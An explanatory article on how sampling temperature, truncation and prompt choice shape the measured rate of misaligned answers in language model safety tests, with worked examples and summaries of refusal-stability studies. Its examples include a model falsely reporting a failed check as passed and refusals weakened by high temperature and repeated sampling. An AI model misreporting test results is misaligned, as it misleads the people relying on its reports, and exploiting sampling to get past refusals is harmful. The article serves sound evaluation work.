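# Sampling temperature, prompt selection and the limits of testing a language model's behaviour

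## What is a test of a language model's behaviour measuring?

A language model is a computer program that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of every possible continuation. A separate step then draws one continuation at random according to those probabilities, and the user reads it as the model's answer. Before companies release such a model, they and outside researchers test it for misaligned outputs, which are answers or actions that conflict with the developers' intentions and meet a stated criterion for misalignment. In most tests, the tester sends a list of prompts, collects one or more answers to each, and counts the misaligned ones.

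Because the last step is random, the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose a programmer gives a model the log of a software test run and asks for a summary. In 10,000 repetitions, the model produces 9,990 accurate summaries and ten that list a failed check as passed. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see an accurate summary, and may conclude that the model reports test results honestly. A user who gets one of the other ten will conclude the opposite. Each has seen only one of the possible answers. The model's behaviour, if that phrase has an exact meaning, is the whole range of possible answers together with their probabilities, and a test is a sample from it.

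### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The software exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. It draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

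The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens t1, t2, …, tm,

P(answer | x) = P(t1 | x) × P(t2 | x, t1) × … × P(tm | x, t1, …, tm−1)

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, so one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer. The product also shrinks very fast as the answer gets longer. If each token of a 500-token answer had probability one half, that exact answer would turn up about once in 10^150 draws. There is therefore no point in measuring how often a model gives one particular long answer, so testers measure how often it gives a certain kind of answer instead. The ten false summaries above count as the same kind of answer, even though each might be worded differently.

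Aboulalaâ warns against the common description of a model as predicting "the next best word". The network outputs a probability for every token, and choosing one of them is a separate decision with rules of its own. The best known of these rules is the temperature, T, a number that divides every logit before the exponentiation:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its resulting probability. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at T = 1. They become 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003 at T = 0.5, and 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at T = 2. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token and raising it makes the probabilities more even, but the order of the tokens never changes and no probability reaches zero.

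As the temperature T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Most interfaces use temperature 0 to mean greedy decoding, which always picks that token. This makes the answer repeatable, but it may not be an answer that users often see. In a case adapted from Aboulalaâ, the most likely token has probability 0.45 at every step, so sampling at T = 1 reproduces the first ten greedy tokens about once in 2,900 draws. Greedy decoding also may not find the most probable complete answer, because it picks the most likely token at each step regardless of what follows.

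Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction (say, a twentieth) of the most likely token's. Truncation is used because there are many unlikely tokens and their probabilities add up. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as in Aboulalaâ's example, a 500-token answer without truncation is practically certain to contain at least one.

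La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, points out that with top-p and min-p, it matters whether temperature or truncation is applied first. In the three-token example, applying T = 2 first leaves the two most likely tokens with 0.910 of the probability, so top-p with a threshold of 0.95 keeps all three tokens, and the third has a 9% chance. Applying top-p first removes the third token, because the other two hold 0.984 of the probability, and no later change of temperature brings it back. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run open models, truncates first by default, while Aboulalaâ describes temperature first as the convention. Two testers who both report "T = 2, top-p 0.95" may therefore have sampled from different distributions.

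The output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to one prompt under stated sampling settings. The settings are part of the definition because the same network with the same prompt has different output distributions at temperatures of 1 and 0.5. Under greedy decoding, a single answer has all the probability.

### From answers to a probability of failure

The judge is the person or model that decides which answers count as failures, and in large tests it is nearly always another model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. Once the judge is fixed, each prompt x has an elicitation probability, p(x), which is the probability that one sampled answer to x shows the behaviour being tested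 for. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that the judge would flag. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term, and Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query risk. For the request to summarise the test log, p(x) is about 0.001, estimated from the 10,000 answers.

The elicitation probability, like the output distribution, depends on the sampling settings. Under greedy decoding it can only be 0 or 1, because the model can give only one answer to a given prompt. Repeating the summary request ten thousand times under greedy decoding would most likely produce the same accurate summary every time and give no information about the false ones.

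What a test measures also depends on the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on tests that try to provoke harmful answers, separates the criterion testers have in mind from the judge that applies it, and the gap between them can be wide. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the experimenters gave a model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, at temperature 0.8 and with no wording meant to defeat its safeguards. The share of requests with at least one answer counted as harmful was 100% under one judge, 80% under another and 50% under a third. Some of the answers they inspected were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request.

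Part of such a gap comes from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers will flag at least one answer in 100 for about 63% of prompts, even if the model never fails. Sampling more answers uncovers rarer failures but also produces more false flags.

### Four meanings of "how often"

A model meets many prompts, and a single rate for the whole model needs a rule for combining them. The prompt distribution, D, is the stated rule by which test or deployment prompts are drawn. It might be a random sample of last month's user requests, or a benchmark of 300 questions that each count once. When people say how often a model misbehaves, they may mean any of these:

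- the elicitation probability p(x) of one prompt;
- the average of p(x) over D, which is the failure rate per answer when prompts arrive according to D;
- the largest p(x) in a given set of prompts, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk;
- the chance of at least one failure in n uses. For n prompts answered once each, this is 1 − (1 − p(x1)) × … × (1 − p(xn)), and Jones and colleagues call it the aggregate risk.

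Three invented prompts are enough to show how these quantities differ. Prompt B can represent the request to summarise the test log. Prompt A's probability of exactly 0 is an idealisation, because temperature alone never removes an answer completely.

| Prompt | p(x) | At least one failure in 100 answers | At least one failure in 1,000 answers | Share of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
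| B | 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 9.9% |
| C | 0.5 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 0.1% |

If each prompt counts equally, as in a benchmark, the average elicitation probability is 0.167, or one failure in six answers. If prompts are weighted by ordinary use, the average is 0.0006, or about one failure in 1,700 answers. The results differ by a factor of almost 280, although the model, the sampling settings and the judge are the same. The largest elicitation probability is 0.5 under either weighting. Over 1,000 ordinary uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 45%. Prompt C causes five-sixths of the expected failures, although it makes up only one use in a thousand.

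Suppose a tester asks each prompt once. Prompts A and B will almost certainly get acceptable answers, and prompt C will get one half the time, so the test will find no failures in about half of all attempts. A tester who never thought of prompt C will find no failures 99.9% of the time, even though there is a 45% chance of a failure in the next thousand uses.

Which quantity matters depends on what the tester is concerned about. A company that wants to know how many complaints to expect needs the average over its real traffic. If a harm is so serious that one instance is too many, the relevant number is the chance of at least one. The worst-query risk matters most where users can find the worst prompt and send it repeatedly.

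Published figures with the same name often measure different quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes this complaint about the "attack success rate", the usual headline number in tests that try to provoke harmful answers. Some studies compute it from one answer per prompt, while others count a prompt as a success if any of many answers was harmful. Under the second rule, anyone can raise any method's rate by sampling more answers.

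An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows the size of the effect. They put 313 harmful requests, again without any attempt to defeat safeguards, to five open models trained by their developers to refuse such requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A request counts towards the 74.0% whether one of its answers was flagged or all 10,000 were, so the share of all answers that were flagged could be anywhere from 0.0074% to 74%. The two tests also differ in both decoding method and number of answers, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. The results do show that, by this judge's standard, many requests that looked safe under greedy decoding had a small elicitation probability above zero. Jones and colleagues found the same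 for many of their own prompts, often with probabilities below 0.01.

One answer to each of many prompts drawn from D gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the average failure rate over D. The common claim that single-answer tests underestimate failure is therefore wrong for that average, but it is right for the risk of repeated use. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) bases this claim on repeated runs in which most answers were safe and a minority were not. A single answer per prompt cannot show the elicitation probability of any particular prompt, or the largest one in the set.

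The fourth quantity grows with the number of queries, even when the others stay tiny, and public AI services handle billions of queries a day. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days will have none and others two or more. Their footnote equates this chance with the number of queries times the probability of a harmful answer to each, which is approximately right only when the product is well below 1.

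### Sampling the answers and choosing the prompts

Every tester has to choose which prompts to use and how to sample the answers, including the temperature, the truncation rule and the number of answers per prompt. The temperature can raise or lower the chance of a misaligned answer, so the natural starting point is the setting that users will get. La Rosa found in July 2026 that typical defaults lay between 0.6 and 1.0. The published configuration of Llama-3.1-8B sets 0.6, llama.cpp sets 0.8, and the OpenAI and Anthropic API references give 1.0.

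For many leading commercial models, the provider makes much of the choice of sampling settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Google accepts these settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash but ignores them, so a tester who requests temperature 0 gets no error message and may report results at a temperature the model never used. With models like these, testers control little about the sampling except how many answers they draw per prompt.

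The tester's choice of prompts can decide whether a test picks up a problem such as emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that sometimes appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Sampling more answers cannot make up for a missing prompt. If the list contains only prompts A and B, the largest elicitation probability the test can reveal is 0.001, whether the tester samples ten answers to each or ten million.

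## How does temperature change the chance of a misaligned answer?

Dividing every logit by T is the same as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities, and at T = 2 taking their square roots. Squaring shrinks small probabilities far more than large ones, so a low temperature makes misaligned answers rarer if they are unlikely to begin with, but more common if they are already likely.

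### Three prompts at different temperatures

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies. At T = 1, the token that leads to refusal has probability 0.99 and the token that leads to compliance has probability 0.01. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares these to 0.9801 and 0.0001, then rescales them to sum to 1, so the probability of compliance is about 0.0001. Sampling at T = 2 takes the square roots instead, 0.995 and 0.1, and after rescaling the probability of compliance is about 0.09. A tester who draws 100 answers has a 1% chance of seeing any compliance at T = 0.5 and a 63% chance at T = 1, and will almost certainly see some at T = 2.

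Now suppose a programmer asks a model whether a check passed, when it failed. One token, with probability 0.4, begins the false statement that it passed. Six other tokens, with probability 0.1 each, begin differently worded admissions that it failed. At T = 1, the model's answer is true 60% of the time. But greedy decoding always produces the false statement, because no single truthful wording is as likely as the false one. The probability of the false statement is 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, at T = 0.5 and 25% at T = 2.

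The chance of a misaligned answer can also rise and then fall as temperature increases. In a third case, one acceptable token has probability 0.5, a misaligned token has 0.3, and twenty more acceptable tokens have 0.01 each. Low temperatures favour the leading acceptable token, and high temperatures favour the twenty unlikely ones. The misaligned token's probability peaks in between, at about 31% near T = 0.8.

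| Temperature | Harmful request: compliance | Failed check: false statement | Third case: misaligned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 73% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 17% |

A short formula covers all three. Let M be the set of misaligned tokens at one step and A the set of acceptable ones. The odds of a misaligned token change with 1/T as follows:

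d ln(odds) / d(1/T) = (average of ln p over M) − (average of ln p over A)

Here p is a token's probability at T = 1, and each average weights tokens by their probabilities at the current temperature. Raising the temperature therefore makes misaligned tokens more common if they are, on this average, less likely than acceptable ones, and rarer if they are more likely.

The rate at T = 1 is therefore not enough to predict the rate at another temperature. If the 1% chance of compliance in the first case were split evenly among ten tokens, at 0.1% each, compliance would reach 24% at T = 2 instead of 9%. At T = 0.5, it would fall to one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000.

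Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured curves of this kind for correct answers. They put coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions to four open models, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. Nearly every curve had one of two shapes. Either the chance of a correct answer started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, or it started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell. In a common variant of the second shape, the peak came at a temperature very close to zero. This happened mostly on easy questions where greedy decoding gave a wrong answer but a little randomness was enough to produce the right one, much like the question about the failed check. Curves for misaligned answers may not have the same two shapes, but these results count against any general rule that more randomness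 means more failures.

### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

Temperature adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, given the tokens already drawn. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this gives a different distribution from applying temperature to complete answers, which at T = 0.5 would mean squaring the probability of each answer and rescaling once at the end. They call treating the two as equivalent a common misconception.

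Suppose the first token leads to branch A or branch B with probability 0.5 each. Branch A has one possible continuation and branch B has ten equally likely ones, so one complete answer has probability 0.5 and the other ten have 0.05 each. At T = 0.5, token-wise sampling squares the two first-token probabilities and renormalises them. They are equal, so branch A stays at 50%. Tempering whole answers squares the probability of each answer instead, which gives branch A a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and branch B a weight of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so branch A ends up with about 91%.

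The gap comes from the rescaling. Within branch B, squaring turns each continuation's 0.1 into 0.01, and rescaling at that step restores it to 0.1, so branch B loses no probability by being divided into many answers. When the rescaling happens only once, over all complete answers, the 0.1 is not restored, and branch B loses probability to branch A. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two methods agree exactly when the product of the step-by-step rescaling factors is the same for every answer. In the example the products differ, at 0.5 × 1 for branch A and 0.5 × 0.1 for branch B.

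The two procedures can even favour different first tokens. In Karan and Du's example, one first token leads to a single answer with probability 0.40 and another leads to two answers with probability 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.9, but only the ratios matter.) At T = 0.5, the token-wise weights are 0.40² = 0.16 and 0.50² = 0.25, which favour the second token. The whole-answer weights are 0.40² = 0.16 and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, which favour the first. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states that, in general, tempering whole answers favours tokens whose continuations concentrate on a few possibilities, compared with token-wise sampling.

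This matters to a tester who has recorded the probabilities of complete answers at T = 1 and wants the failure rate at another temperature. Suppose branch A is a misaligned stock reply and branch B is a set of varied acceptable ones. Squaring the recorded probabilities predicts a failure rate of 91% at T = 0.5, but the actual rate for users would be 50%. To calculate it correctly, the tester has to rescale the probabilities at every token.

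### Openings, long answers and agent runs

In the example of the harmful request above, the first token determined the whole decision, which is a fair approximation for refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training, and found that the training had changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens much more than those of later ones. Even a model without safety training would probably continue safely if its answer began with a standard refusal phrase, because most of the probability at later steps would go to words that complete the refusal.

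Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of the 91 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding got a refusal beginning "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of sampled answers to refused prompts differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known refusal phrase, and the rest refused in other words.

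A model can therefore depart from its usual opening and still refuse. Howard and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before it had produced any output. In all seven models they studied, the classifier predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. Much of the tendency to refuse is already in place by then, and it can persist after an unusual first word. The first-token example leaves this out, so it probably overstates how much compliance a high temperature produces.

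Other failures can begin at any token, so the chance of one grows with the length of the answer. Suppose that at each step of a 500-token answer, one misaligned token has probability 0.0001 and one acceptable token has the remaining probability. At T = 1, the chance that the answer contains at least one misaligned token is about 5%. At T = 0.5, the chance per step falls to about one in 100 million, and the chance for the whole answer falls to about 0.0005%. At T = 2, the chance per step rises to about 1%, and about 99% of answers contain at least one misaligned token.

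In real answers, some tokens carry more of the risk than others. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took 100 arithmetic solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had got right under greedy decoding. At each position where the most likely next token was a whole number, they compared that token with sampled alternatives, completing every version greedily. In one problem about sports equipment, the greedy price of 20 for a pair of cleats led to the correct total of 115, and a sampled price of 30 led to 105. Some positions were highly sensitive to the choice of token and others were not. Errors were more common where the model's probabilities were more spread out, which is also where sampling most often departs from the greedy token.

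An agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions and reading their results, has many chances to act in a misaligned way. If each of 200 actions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misaligned at T = 1, about 18% of runs contain at least one misaligned action. This calculation assumes that the actions are independent, but they are not, because an agent that falsely records a check as passed will read that note at the next step and may build on it. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) partly accounts for this dependence with a simple model of errors, in which the chance of an improper token changes from step to step and starts higher at higher temperatures.

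### Incoherent answers at very high temperatures

High temperatures greatly increase the combined probability of the many tokens that make no sense at a given point. Suppose that at T = 1, one sensible token has 99% of the probability and 50,000 senseless tokens share the other 1% equally. The senseless tokens together have 63% at T = 1.5 and 96% at T = 2. An answer sampled under these conditions soon turns into a jumble of words.

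Howard and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with its default truncation setting, a top-p of 0.9. An automatic detector for repetition, non-words and improbable word sequences flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.

A judge has no obvious way to classify gibberish. Gibberish raises the measured failure rate if the judge counts every answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, and lowers it if the judge counts only answers that would help someone do harm. Either way, the test would show a strong effect of temperature on misalignment even if only the model's ability to form sentences had changed. Howard and colleagues found that their judges labelled degenerate text unreliably, and sorted the sampled answers to refused prompts into three groups: refusals, coherent non-refusals, and answers that were degenerate or impossible to classify. Without the third group,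 a failure rate measured at T = 1.5 or above is hard to interpret.

### What truncation removes

Truncation prevents much of this incoherence, but it can also remove rare misaligned answers. In the harmful request example, the refusal token has probability 0.99 at T = 1, so top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only that token. Compliance then has probability zero, so a tester will never see it, however many answers they draw.

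If the software applies temperature before top-p, the compliance rate changes abruptly as the temperature rises. The refusal token's probability stays above 0.95 until T reaches about 1.56, so the model never complies below that temperature. Just above it, both tokens survive and compliance jumps from 0 to 5%. Tests at T = 1.5 and T = 1.6 would therefore give very different impressions of the model, even though its probabilities before top-p are almost the same at both temperatures. If the software applies top-p first, compliance stays at zero at every temperature.

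Truncation can also make a misaligned answer more common, because it redistributes the probability of the removed tokens among those that remain. For the question about the failed check, a top-p of 0.8 at T = 1 keeps the false statement but only four of the six truthful ones, which raises the false statement's probability from 40% to 50%.

Thresholds like these are in everyday use. Howard and colleagues report default settings of top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for Qwen2.5, and top-p 0.95 and top-k 64 for the Gemma 4 models. If a test finds no failures under such settings, the result may be accurate for users who keep them, but it does not apply to someone who runs the same open model with truncation switched off.

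### Which temperature to test

*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) points out that the sampling distribution matches the one the model learned only at T = 1. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) adds that online reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training adjusts it according to their scores, acts on the T = 1 distribution. A researcher who wants to know what training has done to a model therefore has good reason to sample at T = 1.

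Many failures at T = 1 could be called accidents of sampling, and *Beyond Sharpening* uses the term "temperature noise" for the part of the error rate that disappears when the temperature drops from 1.0 to 0.6. Separating these errors from the rest is sensible when the question is what a model can solve. It is less helpful for misalignment, because a user who receives a false report is no better off if a lower temperature would probably have prevented it.

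The argument for testing at the deployed setting is that it predicts what users will see. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an AI-testing network of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to reflect the conditions of real use as far as is practical. It also advises them to document and justify their temperature, top-p and top-k, but prescribes no values. The guide mainly covers what models can do, and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in certain ways.

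Testing at T = 1 can understate risk as well as overstate it, so it is not a cautious substitute for testing at the deployed setting. If users get T = 0.6, testing at T = 1 overstates the rate of compliance with the harmful request about twentyfold (1% against 0.05%), but understates how often the model makes the false statement about the failed check (40% against 63%). A tester who can test only one setting should usually choose the one that users will get. Openly published models have no single deployed setting, since anyone can run them at any temperature. For these models, it makes more sense to test at T = 1 without truncation and again at the common defaults.

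For some commercial models the two choices are the same. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service, that model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99. In the example, even a top-p of 0.99 would remove compliance, because the refusal token alone has a probability of 0.99.

Greedy decoding needs only one answer per prompt and makes results easier to reproduce, although NAAIMES warns that some variation remains even at temperature 0. It is also the right setting for a product that itself uses greedy decoding. But it can give a badly wrong estimate of how often a model fails at any other temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why with true/false questions that the model answers in a single token. Suppose the model's chance of a correct answer at T = 1 is spread evenly across questions between one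 third and 1. The average score is then two thirds. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0, which raises the average to three quarters.

The same rounding is more damaging when failures are rare. If the chance of a misaligned answer is spread evenly between 0 and 10% across such questions, the failure rate at T = 1 is 5%, but greedy decoding finds no failures.

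Miller argues against the common practice of lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy. In his first example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and greedy decoding leaves the average unchanged at one half. It removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Drawing more answers per question can reduce the randomness within questions, but reducing the effect of the variance between questions requires more questions. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature.

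A tester might also raise the temperature to find failures faster. For the harmful request, a tester needs about 230 answers at T = 1 to have a 90% chance of seeing compliance, but about 25 at T = 2. If the model gives a coherent misaligned answer at the higher temperature, it can also give that answer at T = 1 without truncation, but the test doesn't directly measure how often it would. Raising the temperature can also make a failure harder to find. For example, the false statement about the failed check becomes rarer as the temperature rises.

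Sampling answers at several temperatures reduces that risk. When Orly and colleagues looked for at least one correct answer among many attempts, dividing the attempts evenly among temperatures did only slightly worse than using a single well-tuned temperature, because some attempts always fell in a useful range. A tester looking for an unknown failure has nothing to tune the temperature on, so an even split is the safer choice for a search. However, the pooled results would not give the failure rate at any one temperature.

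## What did experiments that varied the temperature find?

Most published experiments on temperature and misbehaviour measure refusals. The experimenters send a model harmful requests at several temperatures, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or as some degree of help. In several of these experiments, the average rate of compliance barely rose with temperature, or fell, while the answers to many individual prompts became less predictable. Experiments on misaligned actions, such as an agent breaking the law to make a profit, are far rarer. In the most informative one, the average rate of misaligned actions changed a great deal with temperature for some models.

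### Decision flips in four small models

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network). Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, with truncation switched off, producing 70,080 answers. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help (limited information with warnings) or compliance.

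A decision flip is a change in the label when the same prompt is sampled again. Larsen counted a prompt as flipping at a given temperature if its five answers did not all get the same label.

| Prompts with a decision flip in five answers | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
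| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

Much of the increase came between T = 0 and T = 0.3, so a low temperature is not a close substitute for greedy decoding. Above T = 0.3, the rate for Qwen 3 8B hardly changed, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B kept rising.

A prompt counts as flipping if even one answer differs from the rest, so these rates can overstate how inconsistent the models were. Llama's answers matched the most common label for their prompt 98.5% of the time at T = 0 and 92.6% of the time at T = 1.

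The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers, across all temperatures, had the same label. By this standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Inconsistent answers to copyright requests are usually less serious than inconsistent answers to requests about weapons, so the flip rate is a poor guide to how much harm the answers could do.

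### Why compliance can fall while flips increase

Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers across the four models. Larsen's other totals imply an average of about 6% over all the temperatures. The low compliance at T = 1 seems to conflict with the flip rates, which were highest at that temperature for three of the four models.

The two results are compatible because the average and the flip rate depend on the elicitation probabilities in different ways. Suppose the judge uses only two labels, and a prompt gets compliance with probability p. The chance that n answers contain a flip is

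1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of a flip is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. Average compliance is the mean of p over the prompts. If the probabilities move away from 0 and 1, flips become more common whether the mean rises, falls or stays the same.

For example, suppose that at T = 0 a model complies with 5 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 95. At T = 1, it complies with each of 25 requests 12% of the time and always refuses the other 75. Average compliance has fallen from 5% to 3%. But if the model answers each request five times, about 12 requests will show a flip between complying and refusing, compared with none at T = 0.

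Many of Larsen's flips also involved no full compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped at least once in 20 answers. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, so more than half of the prompts that flipped had only moved between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as compliance, 17.8% of prompts flipped.

Larsen suggests that average compliance fell because some answers at T = 1 were too incoherent to help with the harmful request, but did not measure incoherence. La Rosa's results make this plausible for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about 30 percentage points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. If Larsen is right, the lower compliance rate reflects a loss of ability rather than an improvement in safety.

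### How much of the instability comes from the judge?

Larsen found flips even at T = 0, where greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. All five greedy answers were identical for only 73.4% of prompts with Llama and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. The likely cause is small rounding differences in the graphics processors, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

The judge, Haiku, also added noise, because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and could label the same text differently each time. Among the prompts with five identical greedy answers, Haiku gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 therefore came from the judge alone.

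The true number is probably higher, because this check covers only prompts with identical answers. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0, but only one or two of Llama's 45. Judge noise of this size cannot explain Llama's rise from 5.1% to 23.6%, unless the judge becomes much less consistent when the answers vary more. Larsen could not run the same check on the other two models.

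Judges can also disagree about the boundary between labels. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same label as Haiku to 89.1% of the answers from Llama and Qwen 2.5. When Larsen kept only those answers, the share of prompts with a flip fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so about two thirds of the flips remained. Some of the discarded answers were probably borderline cases that reflected real variation in the model, so judge noise probably does not account for the whole drop.

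Larsen recommends drawing more answers per prompt at higher temperatures. At T = 1, a single answer from Llama matched the majority label of its five answers 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% at T = 0. But the majority label is a lenient standard for safety, because a prompt that gets four refusals and one full set of harmful instructions counts as refused.

### Averages that hide changes in individual prompts

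In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied temperature together with quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. They tested nine models at three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 answers. For the models most vulnerable to harmful requests, decision instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

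The 53.0% is a maximum. It is not directly comparable with Larsen's 23.6% because a flip rate depends on the prompts, the judge and how many answers the tester draws. Each extra answer is another chance to see a different label.

In one model, quantization had a clearer effect on the average attack success rate. At 4 bits, the rate for SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at the outset, rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, but for seven of the nine models the rate stayed the same or fell. Prasad and Pal also found that the combined effect of quantization and a high temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

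Experiments from 2023 and 2024 found that changing the sampling settings alone could weaken a model's refusals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* repeated part of this work with two Llama 2 models, 100 harmful requests and 49 sampling settings. It sampled 49 answers to each request at each setting. The average chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with the temperature.

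The probabilities for individual requests explain the difference. As the temperature rose, the chance of a harmful answer fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly more. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. But a request with a 2% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 49 attempts. The experimenters therefore attribute the apparent weakening mainly to combining high randomness with many attempts.

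Changing the temperature changes the average harmfulness score of some models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 and found a higher average score at 0.7 in every Llama-based model, but no discernible effect in the Mistral-based models.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, distinguishes "churn", the share of prompts whose label changes between two conditions, from "shift", the change in the overall rate. Kaya compared three small models with 8-bit copies of themselves, using greedy decoding throughout and conditions that made refusals easier to lose. Between 3.0% and 10.1% of prompts changed label, but no overall rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. So even a tiny disturbance can cause churn among prompts on which the model is nearly undecided.

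A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B showed a real shift in how often it helped. Among 400 prompts written to get past refusals, 54 got help only from the original and 13 only from the copy. The churn was therefore 67 prompts, and the share that got help fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. If 54 prompts had changed in each direction, the churn would have been larger but the shift would have been zero. Similarly, a higher flip rate at T = 1 does not show that a model has become less safe on average. A tester has to compare the average rates at the two temperatures to establish that.

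### Refusals at temperatures above 1

Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures than either Larsen or Prasad and Pal did. They gave seven open models 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts and sampled ten answers to each prompt at T = 1, 1.5 and 2, using truncation to keep most answers coherent. For the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, they measured how often the sampled answers were also refusals.

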